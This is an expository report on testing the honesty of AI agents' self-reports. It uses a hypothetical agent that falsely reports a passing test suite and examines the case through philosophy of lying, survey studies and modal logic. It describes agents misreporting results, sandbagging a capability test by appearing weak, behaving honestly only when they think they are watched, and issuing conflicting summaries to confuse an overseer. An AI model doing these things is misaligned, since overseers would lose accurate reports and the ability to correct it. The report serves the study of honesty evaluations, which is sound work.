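# Evaluating the honesty of AI self-reports when the overseer may already know the truth

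## False reports and what an overseer knows

An honesty evaluation tests whether an AI system states what it believes. Developers and researchers run these tests on chatbots and on AI agents, which use a language model to operate software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People who give work to an agent rarely check every step. They use its report to decide whether to accept the result, investigate a failure or intervene. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, point out that a person can have full authority to stop a system and still lack the information needed to use that authority.

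In their example, an agent has to run a test suite (the automatic checks that programmers run on their code) and report whether all the tests passed. One test fails, and the log records the failure, but the agent reports, "All tests passed." Suppose this report goes to an engineer who will release the code if the tests passed. The agent's statement is a self-report, which is a statement by an AI system about its own actions, reasoning, beliefs, aims or abilities. The engineer is the overseer, who receives the report and decides what to do based on it. The overseer can also be a program, such as a second AI model that reviews the first one's work.

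### Honesty and accuracy

The agent may have been honest even though its report is false. The software around a language model often shortens a tool's output before the model reads it. If the software cut the line about the failed test, the agent may have concluded that everything passed and said so. A report is honest if it matches what the speaker believes and accurate if it matches the facts, so in that case the agent's report would be honest but inaccurate.

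A report can also be dishonest but accurate by luck. Suppose every test passes, but the agent misreads a log left over from an earlier run, concludes that one test failed, and reports "All tests passed" anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him.

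Writers on AI use these words in different ways. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use "truthfulness" for what this report calls accuracy. They count an answer as honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable. By this definition, an agent that thinks it 60% likely that all the tests passed is honest when it answers that they did. Friedl and colleagues add that an agent can always be honest, even when it doesn't know enough to be accurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large test of honesty in language models, uses "accuracy" to mean the correctness of the model's beliefs. It argues that many earlier benchmarks presented as tests of honesty measure accuracy in this sense, so a well-informed model can pass for an honest one.

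In the test-suite example, the log shows whether the report is accurate but not whether it is honest, because it doesn't record how the agent interpreted what happened. The same limit applies to a check described in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which compares an agent's claim of success with a fresh grading of the run. The fresh grading matters because the original score may be wrong, and an agent that contradicts a wrong score may be right. But even a careful regrade shows only that the claim was false, not that the agent knew it. Figures from real use have a similar limit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a count by Tang and colleagues, who went through 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour they found, but the count doesn't show how many of those reports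 were dishonest.

To judge whether a report is honest, testers need evidence of what the agent believed when it made the report. The agent's written reasoning may provide it. In the example from Xiao and colleagues, the reasoning just before the report contains the sentence "One test failed; the suite did not pass." They call the report an "honesty bug" only when they have this kind of evidence, and otherwise leave open whether it was honest. Testers can also ask the model a neutral question and take its answer as a sign of what it believes.

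It is disputed whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world from which probabilities follow. A thought experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why deception is hard to define without some notion of belief. A program tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and a second to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and will not admit it. This output looks deceitful, but the program does not select any statement for its effect on anyone's beliefs.

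### Five positions of the overseer

Suppose now that the agent did read the line about the failed test and believes the test failed. The run and the false report stay the same, and only the engineer's position changes.

| Overseer | What the engineer believes about the tests | What the agent believes about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | She does not know whether they all passed | Usually, that she does not know |
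| Privately informed | She knows that one failed | That she does not know |
| Detectably informed | She knows that one failed | That she knows; she has not realised that the agent is aware of this |
| Openly informed | She knows that one failed | That she knows; each is aware that the other is aware, and so on |
| Misinformed | She believes that they all passed | Either that she holds this false belief, or something else |

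An uninformed engineer has not seen the log and has only the report to rely on. The false report could mislead her about the code, and she could release the code as a result.

Suppose instead that a dashboard has already shown her the failure, and that the agent does not know the dashboard exists. She is then privately informed. The report cannot make her believe that the tests passed, though the agent may expect it to. She could still learn something about the agent by comparing its statement with what she already knows.

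The detectably informed engineer has opened the log herself. The agent finds her name in the file's access record, which she has forgotten exists. The agent now has no reason to expect her to believe that the tests passed. The report could still lead her to think that the *agent* believes they did, in which case she might put the false statement down to an honest mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a crime boss, Maximilian, in the same position. He secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant, and he tells Alessandro that there are no informants in the organisation. Maximilian can hardly hope that Alessandro will believe this, but he hopes Alessandro will think that Maximilian believes it, and will feel safe.

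A false report can't be expected to deceive an engineer who openly knows the truth. For example, she may have pasted the failing line into the conversation, and the agent may have acknowledged it before reporting that all tests passed. The statement could still fill a required box on a release form or put a denial on record. Similarly, a student who has plagiarised may deny it to a dean when both of them know the truth. The philosopher Andreas Stokke's interpretation is that the student wants them both to proceed as if she had not done it.

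The misinformed engineer has heard from a colleague that the suite passed, so the report gives her no new belief about the tests. It could still stop her from correcting her false belief, for instance if she was about to open the log and now decides not to.

### Beliefs about beliefs

These cases vary in what the agent believes about the tests, what the engineer believes about the tests, and what the agent believes about the engineer. Each of these beliefs can change without the others. Removing the failed test from the log before the agent reads it changes what the agent believes about the tests but not what the engineer believes. Giving the engineer a dashboard that the agent doesn't know about changes only her belief about the tests. Letting the agent find her name in the access record changes what it believes about her but not what she knows.

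An agent can respond to what the engineer knows only if it has some sign of that knowledge. If two runs differ only in a dashboard hidden from the agent, the agent has no reason to report differently, even though its report may mislead the engineer in one run and fail in the other. If they differ in an access record entry that the agent can see, its report may well change. A tester therefore has to vary what the agent believes about its overseer to learn what it will try, and vary what the overseer actually knows to learn whether the attempt works.

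Some experiments isolate the listener in this way. In KnownLieBench, the benchmark from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a customer-service agent makes the same claim to three customers who differ only in how much they trust it. The most trusting customer accepts the claim, while the most wary looks up the policy and rejects it. Shkolnikov ran guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

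A first-order belief is about the world, such as the belief that a test failed. A second-order belief is about someone's first-order belief, such as the agent's belief that the engineer thinks the tests passed. The detectably informed engineer and the openly informed engineer differ in their third-order beliefs, which are about what the agent thinks they believe.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe a case in which an AI's false belief about what a human knows decides the outcome. The human wants to find out whether the AI reports its ability truthfully, and can already see how capable it is. The AI thinks it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It believes that the human will learn its ability only from what it chooses to show, and will deploy it only if that ability looks low. A highly capable AI therefore expects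 to do best by appearing weak. The human sees the mismatch and declines to deploy it, so the false report prevents the deployment it was meant to secure. If the AI had understood what the human knew and was testing, a truthful report would have been its best choice.

Common knowledge is the last case in the series. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969. Common knowledge is much stronger than everyone merely knowing a fact, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows. Every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again. Nobody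 has learned anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that they know that she knows.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples suggests that these higher levels can affect what people do. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realised that she was the messy one, and wiped her face. So at the second ring, both wipe their faces. Neither could have worked this out before the announcement, even though each could already see that at least one of them was messy.

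A failing line in a conversation that the engineer and the agent can both read has the same effect as the cook's announcement. A log that each has read separately does not, because each may think the other hasn't opened it. Strict common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of each knowing that the other knows, and some philosophers doubt that people ever reach it, but a shared message comes close enough for most practical purposes.

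### Testing on what the overseer can check

An overseer who wants to know whether an agent is honest usually asks about things she can check, because otherwise she cannot grade the answers. She then relies on the agent for things she cannot check. For example, an engineer might plant a failing test in each of fifty runs, ask each time whether the suite passed, and find that the agent reports every failure. If she then stops reading the logs, she is no longer informed as she was during the trial, and she is counting on the agent to behave the same way when she is uninformed.

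The online post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* raises the question of whether a system trained to answer honestly where humans can check will also do so where they cannot. Friedl and colleagues show how it might not, using the example of an agent that learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the agent may learn to say whether the code is correct, or it may learn to say what the engineer would say. Both policies fit the training data equally well. They give different answers only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which the second policy labels "correct" because she would.

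They also prove a general version of this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform perfectly in training over the others. The method may then produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator's mistakes occur in training and follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up imitating the evaluator. The theorem for the error-free case shows that imitation is possible, but not how often it happens. It also covers only training that judges agents by their behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that examines the model's internals.

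The engineer's fifty runs are a test, not training, but their results are ambiguous in a similar way. An agent that always reports failures would have given her fifty correct reports, but so would an agent that reports failures only when it thinks she can find out for herself, if it thought so each time. She cannot tell the two apart from her results unless she also knows what the agent believed about her while it was answering. If she hid the planted failures well and the agent took her to be uninformed, the fifty reports are some evidence of how it will behave once she stops looking. They are much weaker evidence if she had the log open in the same window.

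## Lying to someone who already knows the truth: philosophical definitions and surveys

Suppose an agent reports "All tests passed" to an engineer, knowing that she has the log of the failed tests open. Many people would call this a lie, yet the agent can hardly have expected to fool her. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether a speaker can lie in such a situation. A tester who counts an AI system's lies has to take a side, because she must decide whether to include false reports to an overseer who already knows the truth.

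### The traditional definition

On the traditional definition, a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes is false, intending the other person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this definition into four conditions, which concern the statement, the speaker's belief, the addressee and the speaker's intention.

A liar has to make a statement, in words or another conventional sign. A person can lie by nodding or in Morse code, but not by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried. Silence can be a lie only if the people involved have agreed beforehand that it stands for an answer. An agent that leaves the failed test out of its report therefore hasn't lied, though it may have deceived the engineer.

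The liar also has to believe that the statement is false. It doesn't have to be false, so Sartre's prisoner lied to his guards even though Gris was in the cemetery. A statement the speaker believes to be true is not a lie, even if it is meant to mislead. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* gives the example of a doctor whose dying patient wants news of her son. The doctor found him in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would mislead the patient without being a lie.

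The statement needs an addressee. If two criminals know that the FBI is listening to their phone call and mention a false time for a pick-up, they are trying to deceive the FBI but are not lying to it, because they are speaking to each other. The speaker must also believe that the addressee is a person, which rules out lying to a dog or a robot. This requirement fits badly with AI oversight, where the overseer may be a program. Some philosophers reject it. In one of their examples, a householder wakes at night, wonders whether there are burglars downstairs, and shouts that he is bringing his rifle down when he has no rifle. He seems to be lying even if nobody is there.

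Finally, the liar has to intend the addressee to believe the statement. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if he expects the visitor to take it as a polite way of saying the moment is inconvenient. Most of the dispute about informed hearers concerns this condition.

### Lying and deceiving

A girl who tells a friend that she got no homework today, when she knows she did, has lied even if the friend doesn't believe her. Whether she lied depends on what she said, believed and intended. "Deceive", however, describes a result. An act meant to give someone a false belief, or to preserve one, is an attempted deception, and it becomes a deception only if it works. If an agent knows that the tests failed but tells an engineer that they passed, hoping to convince her, it has lied to her and attempted to deceive her. But if she has already seen the failure on her dashboard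 without the agent knowing, it hasn't deceived her about the tests.

In 1977 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished eight kinds of deception, based on four possible results and whether the deceiver causes or merely allows them. The victim may gain a false belief, keep a false belief that she would otherwise have given up, lose a true belief, or fail to gain a true one.

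| Result for the engineer | The agent causes it | The agent allows it |
|---|---|---|
| She gains a false belief | It tells her that all the tests passed | It says nothing while she reads an out-of-date notice that they passed |
| She keeps a false belief | It confirms her colleague's mistaken account just as she is about to check the log | It does not correct her colleague's account |
| She loses a true belief | It distracts her with other problems until she forgets the failure | It does not remind her when she forgets |
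| She fails to gain a true belief | It deletes the failing line before she opens the log | It leaves the failure out of its report |

Philosophers disagree about how many of these cases are deception. On one view, hiding a fact from someone deceives her only if she comes to believe, or goes on believing, something false. An engineer who forgets the failure, or never hears of it, may have no belief about it at all, and so may be ignorant without being deceived. Chisholm and Feehan also thought that people could deceive by accident. Many other philosophers would say that an agent that never saw the failing line had misled the engineer without deceiving her.

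The difference between gaining a false belief and keeping one matters most when the overseer is already misinformed. In that case, the agent's false report deceives the engineer only if she would otherwise have given up her false belief, or been more likely to. For example, the agent deceived her if she was about to open the log and didn't because of the report. If she was going to release the code without looking at the log anyway, the agent only attempted to deceive her. She ends up with the same belief in both cases, so to distinguish them a tester has to find out what she would have done without the report, as well as what she believes afterwards.

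### False beliefs about the speaker

The traditional definition of lying has a gap, as shown by the example of Maximilian, a crime boss who tells the suspected informant Alessandro that there are no informants in his organisation. Maximilian believes this is false, but he only wants Alessandro to think that Maximilian believes it. The traditional definition therefore implies that Maximilian is trying to deceive Alessandro but not lying to him.

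Many people find that hard to accept, and several philosophers have changed the definition to avoid it. For Bernard Williams, the liar intends to deceive the hearer about what the speaker believes. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposed in 2008 that it is enough for the liar to want the hearer to believe the statement or to believe that the speaker believes it. Don Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) argues more generally that the traditional definition fails even for lies that are meant to deceive.

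A lie about truth is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. A lie about truthfulness is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will think the speaker believes it. Most lies are both, since the hearer usually accepts a statement because the speaker seems to believe it, but Maximilian's lie is only about truthfulness.

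A liar may also intend to deceive someone only about whether a statement is true, and not about whether the liar believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a confidence trick. Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury because he falsely believes that Kraft is about to bid for the company, but Andrew distrusts her. She therefore gets Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, to tell him that the bid is coming and that Sarah believes it isn't. Then she tells Andrew herself that the bid is coming. She expects him to conclude that she is trying to lie but has told the truth by mistake, so that he believes her statement without thinking that she believes it.

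Under Mahon's definition, both Maximilian and Sarah are lying. Under Harry Frankfurt's stricter account, which requires both intentions at once, neither is. The disagreement matters for the engineer whose knowledge the agent can detect. The agent may be trying to convince her that its false report was an honest mistake, and she might then fix the way it reads its logs and go on trusting its reports. A tester using the traditional definition would not record the false report as a lie.

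### Lies that fool nobody

Thomas Carson described two cases in 2006 in which the speaker seems to have no deceptive intention of either sort. In the first, a dean has conclusive evidence that a student cheated in an exam, but the dean is afraid of lawsuits and punishes only students who confess. The student knows all this and says, "I did not cheat." In the second, Bill has seen Bob commit a murder. Bill and the investigator both know that clear video evidence shows Bill witnessing it, but a conviction requires an eyewitness statement. Bob has threatened to kill Bill if he talks, so Bill says that he didn't see any murder.

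These are bald-faced lies, in which it is common knowledge between speaker and hearer that the statement is false. Viebahn gives two reasons to think that Bill does not intend to deceive. Bill speaks to protect his life, so any deception would be a side effect. He also knows that the investigator knows the truth, and nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe is impossible. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has just acknowledged the failing line in its conversation with the engineer.

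Roy Sorensen added another kind of case, the knowledge-lie, in which the speaker wants to stop the hearer from knowing something without expecting to make him believe the opposite. In the film *Spartacus* (1960), Roman soldiers want to know which of a group of captured rebel slaves is Spartacus. One slave after another stands up and shouts "I'm Spartacus!" They can't all expect the Romans to believe them, but together they keep the Romans from knowing which of them is Spartacus. Whether they deceive anyone depends partly on whether belief comes in degrees. If it does, each shout may shift the Romans' confidence towards the wrong man, and someone who counts that shift as a small false belief will say that the slaves are deceiving them.

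An AI agent could do something similar. If it can't persuade the engineer that the suite passed, it might write several conflicting summaries of the run, so that she can't tell which one to rely on. She would then no longer know that the suite had failed, even though she hadn't come to believe that it had passed.

### Lying without an intention to deceive

Carson, Sorensen, Fallis, Jennifer Saul and Andreas Stokke all concluded that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. They needed another way to distinguish lies from jokes, irony and lines in a play, because actors also say things they don't believe.

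Carson proposed that a liar guarantees, or "warrants", the truth of the statement. An actor gives no such guarantee, but the student doesn't seem to give one either. Carson writes that guaranteeing a statement makes sense only when the speaker is inviting others to believe it. He also holds that two hardened negotiators aren't lying when they misstate their top price, if each knows that the other is doing the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this reasoning, the student and the witness aren't lying either. Sorensen raised the related objection that nobody can vouch for a statement when everyone present knows it is false.

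In Saul's version, a liar has to believe that she is speaking where such a guarantee is in force. Saul is unsure whether citizens of a totalitarian state are lying when they praise the regime in words that neither they nor their listeners believe. Since everyone knows why they say these things, the words may no longer carry a guarantee.

Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. To count as an assertion, a statement only has to be believable to someone with no other information. In one of his examples, a famous musician is avoiding a caller. She can hear the piano over the phone, and the musician's servant claims to be dusting the keys. Critics reply that Sorensen never says exactly what an assertion is, and that a statement nobody could believe may not be one.

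Fallis's 2009 definition of lying relies on a rule of ordinary conversation, that people should not say what they believe to be false. You lie if you break this rule while believing that it applies. But an ironic speaker can meet this definition without lying, as when Shakespeare's Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man to convey the opposite. Fallis therefore revised the definition to require that the speaker intend to communicate something false. He thinks a guilty suspect who says "I did not do it" meets this requirement even if nobody will believe him. The suspect may also want to tell the police that they will never convict him, but he still wants them to accept his denial for the purposes of the conversation.

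For Stokke, a liar proposes that everyone accept a statement for the purposes of the conversation, while believing it to be false. People can accept a statement in this way without believing it. Two guests at a party may talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains something else, because the phrase still identifies the right man. Stokke's account naturally describes an agent that enters "All tests passed" on a release form in front of an engineer who knows better. The agent proposes that they both proceed as if the tests had passed. The objection is that proposing to go along with a pretence may be too weak to count as asserting anything, and therefore too weak to count as lying.

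### Two defences of the intention to deceive

One defence of the older view denies that the student asserts anything. Chisholm and Feehan had already defined assertion in a way that leads to this result. They hold that a speaker asserts a statement only if he thinks the hearer is justified in believing both that he accepts it and that he intends to help convince her that he accepts it. For them, a lie is an assertion that the speaker does not believe, and it is wrong because it betrays the hearer's trust. In an example they take from Kant, a thief seizes a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money, and the man says that he has none. The man doesn't think the thief has any reason to trust him, so on their view he makes no assertion and tells no lie.

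Carson objected that a notoriously dishonest person could then never lie to people who he knows distrust him. Suppose the engineer in an evaluation catches an agent making ten false reports and tells it that she no longer believes anything it says. If the agent now thinks she has no reason to take its reports as sincere, its eleventh false report would not count as a lie, and its record would improve because she had stopped trusting it. According to the encyclopedia, Carson's own definition has the same problem, since the notorious liar's audience won't accept his guarantee either.

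Ishani Maitra similarly argues that the student only acts as if he were making an assertion. Viebahn replies that if the student says "I did not cheat," the dean can sensibly ask, "Are you sure you didn't cheat?" That question makes sense after an assertion, but not after someone has merely acted one out. An engineer could ask the agent the same sort of question when it reports "All tests passed", and can hold it to that report whether or not the report counts as an assertion.

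Jennifer Lackey agrees that the student is lying but argues that he does intend to be deceptive, because a person can be deceptive by concealing information as well as by spreading false beliefs. The student conceals his admission of guilt, which is the one thing the dean needs before he can punish him. Bill withholds his eyewitness statement in the same way. Lackey's definition keeps the link between lying and deception but widens deception to include hiding evidence.

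Fallis replied to her in 2015 that bald-faced lies are not deceptive. The student's case supports him. The dean already knows everything the confession would tell him about the exam, so he is neither mistaken nor ignorant. His own rule just doesn't permit him to act without a confession. Calling this deception stretches the word beyond Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds, which all involve either a false belief or a missing true one. Viebahn makes the related point that the standard definitions require the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the statement, and concealing a confession involves no such intention.

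Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, accepts that both defences weaken the usual examples. A gambler whose wife has caught him with betting tickets, for instance, may deny gambling because he hopes to make her slightly less sure. Krstić therefore uses a different case, in which a murderer named Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police knock and ask whether he is there. Pinocchio is afraid of Tony and says that Tony definitely isn't in the house. But he knows that his nose grows whenever he intends to lie, that the police know this, and that Tony doesn't. He wants the police to look at his nose and work out the truth, so he asserts something he believes to be false without trying to conceal anything from them.

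A defender of Lackey's view could say that the nose reveals the truth while the statement still hides it. Krstić answers that Pinocchio doesn't intend the statement to hide anything, and the definition requires that intention. A harder objection is that the speaker in such a case may be deceiving the murderer, who thinks the police believe the story. Krstić avoids this by changing the example so that the murderer is elsewhere and never hears of the conversation. The speaker is now a bar owner who believes he always blushes when he lies.

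These examples make a good case that lying doesn't *always* involve an attempt to deceive or conceal. They are weaker evidence about ordinary bald-faced lies, in which the speaker usually has something to gain from the denial. Suppose a company blocks a release only when the agent itself reports a failure. The engineer knows that the test failed, but she can't stop the release without the agent's admission. If the agent denies the failure, it is in the student's position. Lackey and Fallis would agree on everything that happened but describe the agent's report differently.

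### What ordinary speakers say

Most of these philosophers want a definition that fits the everyday use of the word "lie". They disagree about the test cases, and their theories may have shaped their intuitions, so some have surveyed other people.

An early survey by Coleman and Kay (1981) asked people to rate statements on a scale from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, by Arico and Fallis, reports that an ordinary lie averaged 6.96. A false statement that the speaker disbelieved but made without intending to deceive averaged 4.70, and a statement that the speaker did not believe to be false averaged 3.48. The respondents evidently cared about the intention to deceive, but less than about what the speaker believed.

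Arico and Fallis ran a larger study with 216 introductory philosophy students. They wrote four versions of each of six stories: an honest statement, an ordinary lie, a bald-faced lie, and a falsehood to which the speaker added a disclaimer. Each student read one version of each type, taken from different stories, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the character had lied. Nearly 94% gave the bald-faced lie the highest rating. Bald-faced lies averaged 6.88, ordinary lies 6.89, and falsehoods with a disclaimer 6.34.

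This is strong evidence that people consider bald-faced lies to be lies. It counts against philosophers who say that such statements are lies only in a loose sense. It doesn't show that people think lying is possible without an intention to deceive, because Arico and Fallis didn't ask about the speaker's intention. They did, however, think it highly unlikely that 98% of the students had read such an intention into the stories.

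Later surveys make that possibility look much more likely. According to Viebahn, Jörg Meibauer found in 2016 that people clearly judged bald-faced lies to be lies but also said the speakers intended to deceive. *No need for an intention to deceive?* (Rutschmann and Wiegmann, 2017) found the same pattern for bald-faced lies in two experiments with five scenarios covering three kinds of lie.

Here the respondents disagree with nearly all the philosophers. Carson and his allies say that the student lies without intending to deceive. Many of their opponents agree that he doesn't intend to deceive, and conclude that he therefore doesn't lie. The respondents say that he both lies and intends to deceive, which is closest to Lackey's position. They may be using "deceive" as broadly as she does. They may also think that the speaker irrationally hopes to be believed, or they may disapprove of him and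 choose the harsher answer. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is right.

Krstić and Alex Wiegmann got a different result when they tested the Pinocchio case. Viebahn reports that clear majorities said that Pinocchio was lying and that he did not intend to deceive the police. This supports dropping the requirement better than the bald-faced cases do, because the respondents answered both questions and the story gives Pinocchio an obvious honest purpose.

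Even if people don't think lying requires an intention to deceive, that intention affects their judgement. In *Lying by explaining*, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) presented a story about a physics teacher who tells children that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, knowing this is false. In one version he thinks a more accurate model would only confuse them, and in another he wants to deceive them. Across three experiments with false explanations of this kind, people were more inclined to judge the explanation a lie when the speaker wanted to deceive. Under most of the definitions that don't require an intention to deceive, the teacher is lying in both versions.

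#### The wording of the question

The results of these surveys depend heavily on wording. Viebahn describes a dispute about whether a statement can be a lie if it turns out to be true. When Turri and Turri (2015) asked simply whether the speaker had lied, more than 80% said yes. When they instead offered a choice between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied", 90% chose the second. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that respondents were using the options to say whether the statement was true. When they added to each option that the statement had turned out to be true, a clear majority chose "actually did lie".

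In another experiment, Arico and Fallis asked 209 of the same students about a senator who makes a false claim about an opponent during a long day of television interviews. The senator is either on a news programme or on a comedy show, and may be mistaken about which. When he thought he was on the news, his average rating was 6.55 if he was right and 6.43 if he was really on the comedy show. When he thought he was on the comedy show, the averages were 5.19 if he was really on the news and 4.50 if he was right. His belief about which show he was on affected the ratings much more than which show he was actually on. The ratings were oddly high even when he thought he was on the comedy show, perhaps because people expect politicians to lie. Still, the comparison suggests that a tester who uses "lie" in its ordinary sense should ask what the agent believed about its audience, in this case the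 overseer.

#### Lies told by robots

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) tested whether people apply the word "lie" to machines. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who believes that the manager is in her office and doesn't want visitors. When a guest asks to see her, Ken says that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence. In half of the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had just gone out without Ken's knowledge.

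When the statement was false, 92% said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In every version, about three-quarters or more said Ken intended to deceive the guest. Nearly everyone said he had actually deceived the guest when the statement was false, but fewer than 20% said so when it was true. Most respondents therefore agreed with the philosophers that lying, unlike deceiving, does not require success. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

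Kneer tells readers what Ken thinks, even when Ken is a robot, which is much of what an honesty evaluation has to establish. The results show that people will say a machine lies if they accept that it believes one thing and says another, but not that any real system has such beliefs. The guest in the story also doesn't know the truth, so the study leaves open how people would judge a robot that makes a false statement to someone who does.

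People apply the word "deception" to machines more broadly than any of the philosophical definitions allow. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deceptive behaviour by a robot. They rated hiding a capacity or internal state as the most deceptive and approved of it least. It was rated above the kind of behaviour typified by lying, even though a robot can hide a capacity without stating anything. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* goes further and counts any false, inaccurate or misleading output from a chatbot as deceptive behaviour. In its survey of 220 people, the most common types they had met were over-simplifications and outdated information, neither of which requires the system to believe that what it says is false.

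A tester can learn from a survey of usage which words will mislead her readers. If she reports that an agent "lied" to an openly informed engineer, most people will accept the word, but many will also assume that the agent was trying to fool someone. She can't learn from the survey whether it was, or whether an agent that makes false reports to people who know the truth will also make them to people who don't. She usually needs to know the second before she relies on the agent.

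### The five overseers under the rival definitions

Whether "All tests passed" counts as a lie depends on the definition. In the table below, the agent believes that one test failed. If it thinks the engineer might believe its report, it wants her to believe it. If it thinks she knows about the failure but could still take the report for an honest mistake, it wants her to take it that way.

| Overseer | Traditional definition | Mahon's definition | Chisholm and Feehan | Sorensen, Fallis and Stokke |
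|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Privately informed | Lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Detectably informed | Not a lie | Lie | Lie, if the agent thinks she has reason to take it as sincere | Lie |
| Openly informed | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie, if the report is a real assertion |
| Misinformed, and the agent knows it | Lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |

The verdicts are the same whether the engineer is uninformed or privately informed, because a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind, and the agent has the same beliefs and aims in both cases. A hidden dashboard prevents the agent from deceiving the engineer about the tests, but it doesn't change whether the agent lied.

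Disagreement arises only when the agent thinks the engineer knows the truth. It concerns whether a lie about truthfulness is enough when she is detectably informed, and whether a lie needs a deceptive aim when she is openly informed. Carson and Saul meant their definitions to cover the openly informed engineer, but it is doubtful that they do, since the agent can hardly guarantee to her what they both know is false. Lackey would call the report a lie if the agent makes it to conceal something, such as an admission that would block the release.

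The agent can also be wrong about what she knows. Suppose it believes that she has read the log and that they both know about the failure, but she only opened the file and closed it. It writes "All tests passed" because the form won't accept anything else, and she believes it. She now has a false belief about the tests that the agent did not intend to give her. By the traditional definition it did not lie to her, and most philosophers would say that it misled her without deceiving her. By Fallis's and Stokke's definitions, it may still have lied if it was making a real assertion when it filled in the form.

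Other readers complicate the openly informed case too. The engineer may know that the report is false, but a release manager who sees only the form may not. If the agent addresses the report to both of them and expects the manager to believe it, it is lying to her under every definition in the table. If it addresses only the engineer but expects the manager to read the form later, it is not lying to her under the traditional definition, which also excludes the FBI agents on the phone line. The philosopher Glen Newey's definition would include her, because it covers anyone the speaker believes is listening and wants to deceive. So a tester who makes sure the engineer knows the truth also has to check who else the agent thinks will read the report.

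## Defining lies and deception in modal logic

Programs that work together often exchange messages in a standard language whose rules tend to assume honesty. In FIPA-ACL, for example, a program may inform another only of what it believes. As *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out, this makes every well-formed assertion sincere by definition. Outsiders can't check whether a program obeys the rule, because its beliefs are private. To describe a lie, logicians have to drop the rule and represent what a speaker believes separately from what it states.

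*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines lies and deception in a modal logic, a logic with operators for notions such as belief. It translates existing definitions into formulas, without claiming any new philosophical insight into dishonesty. The formulas show exactly whose beliefs each definition depends on and make it possible to prove what can and can't happen under it.

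### Belief, intention and communication

Let a be the agent that ran the test suite, b the engineer who reads its report, and p the statement that all the tests passed. The logic has three operators:

- B_a p means that a believes p.
- I_a p means that a intends p to be the case.
- C_ab p means that a communicates p to b, in words or otherwise.

The symbols ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if ... then". Operators can be nested, so I_a B_b p means that the agent intends the engineer to believe that all the tests passed.

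Sakama and colleagues interpret the operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Arrows lead from each world to the worlds that fit what the agent believes there. The agent believes p if p is true in all of the worlds the arrows lead to. Intention and communication have their own arrows and work the same way.

The axioms make each agent's beliefs consistent and closed under logical consequence, so an agent that believes some statements also believes whatever follows from them. The same holds for its intentions and communications. Each agent also has perfect introspection, so if it believes something, it believes that it does, and if it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. The same introspection covers its intentions and communications. An agent also intends every communication it makes.

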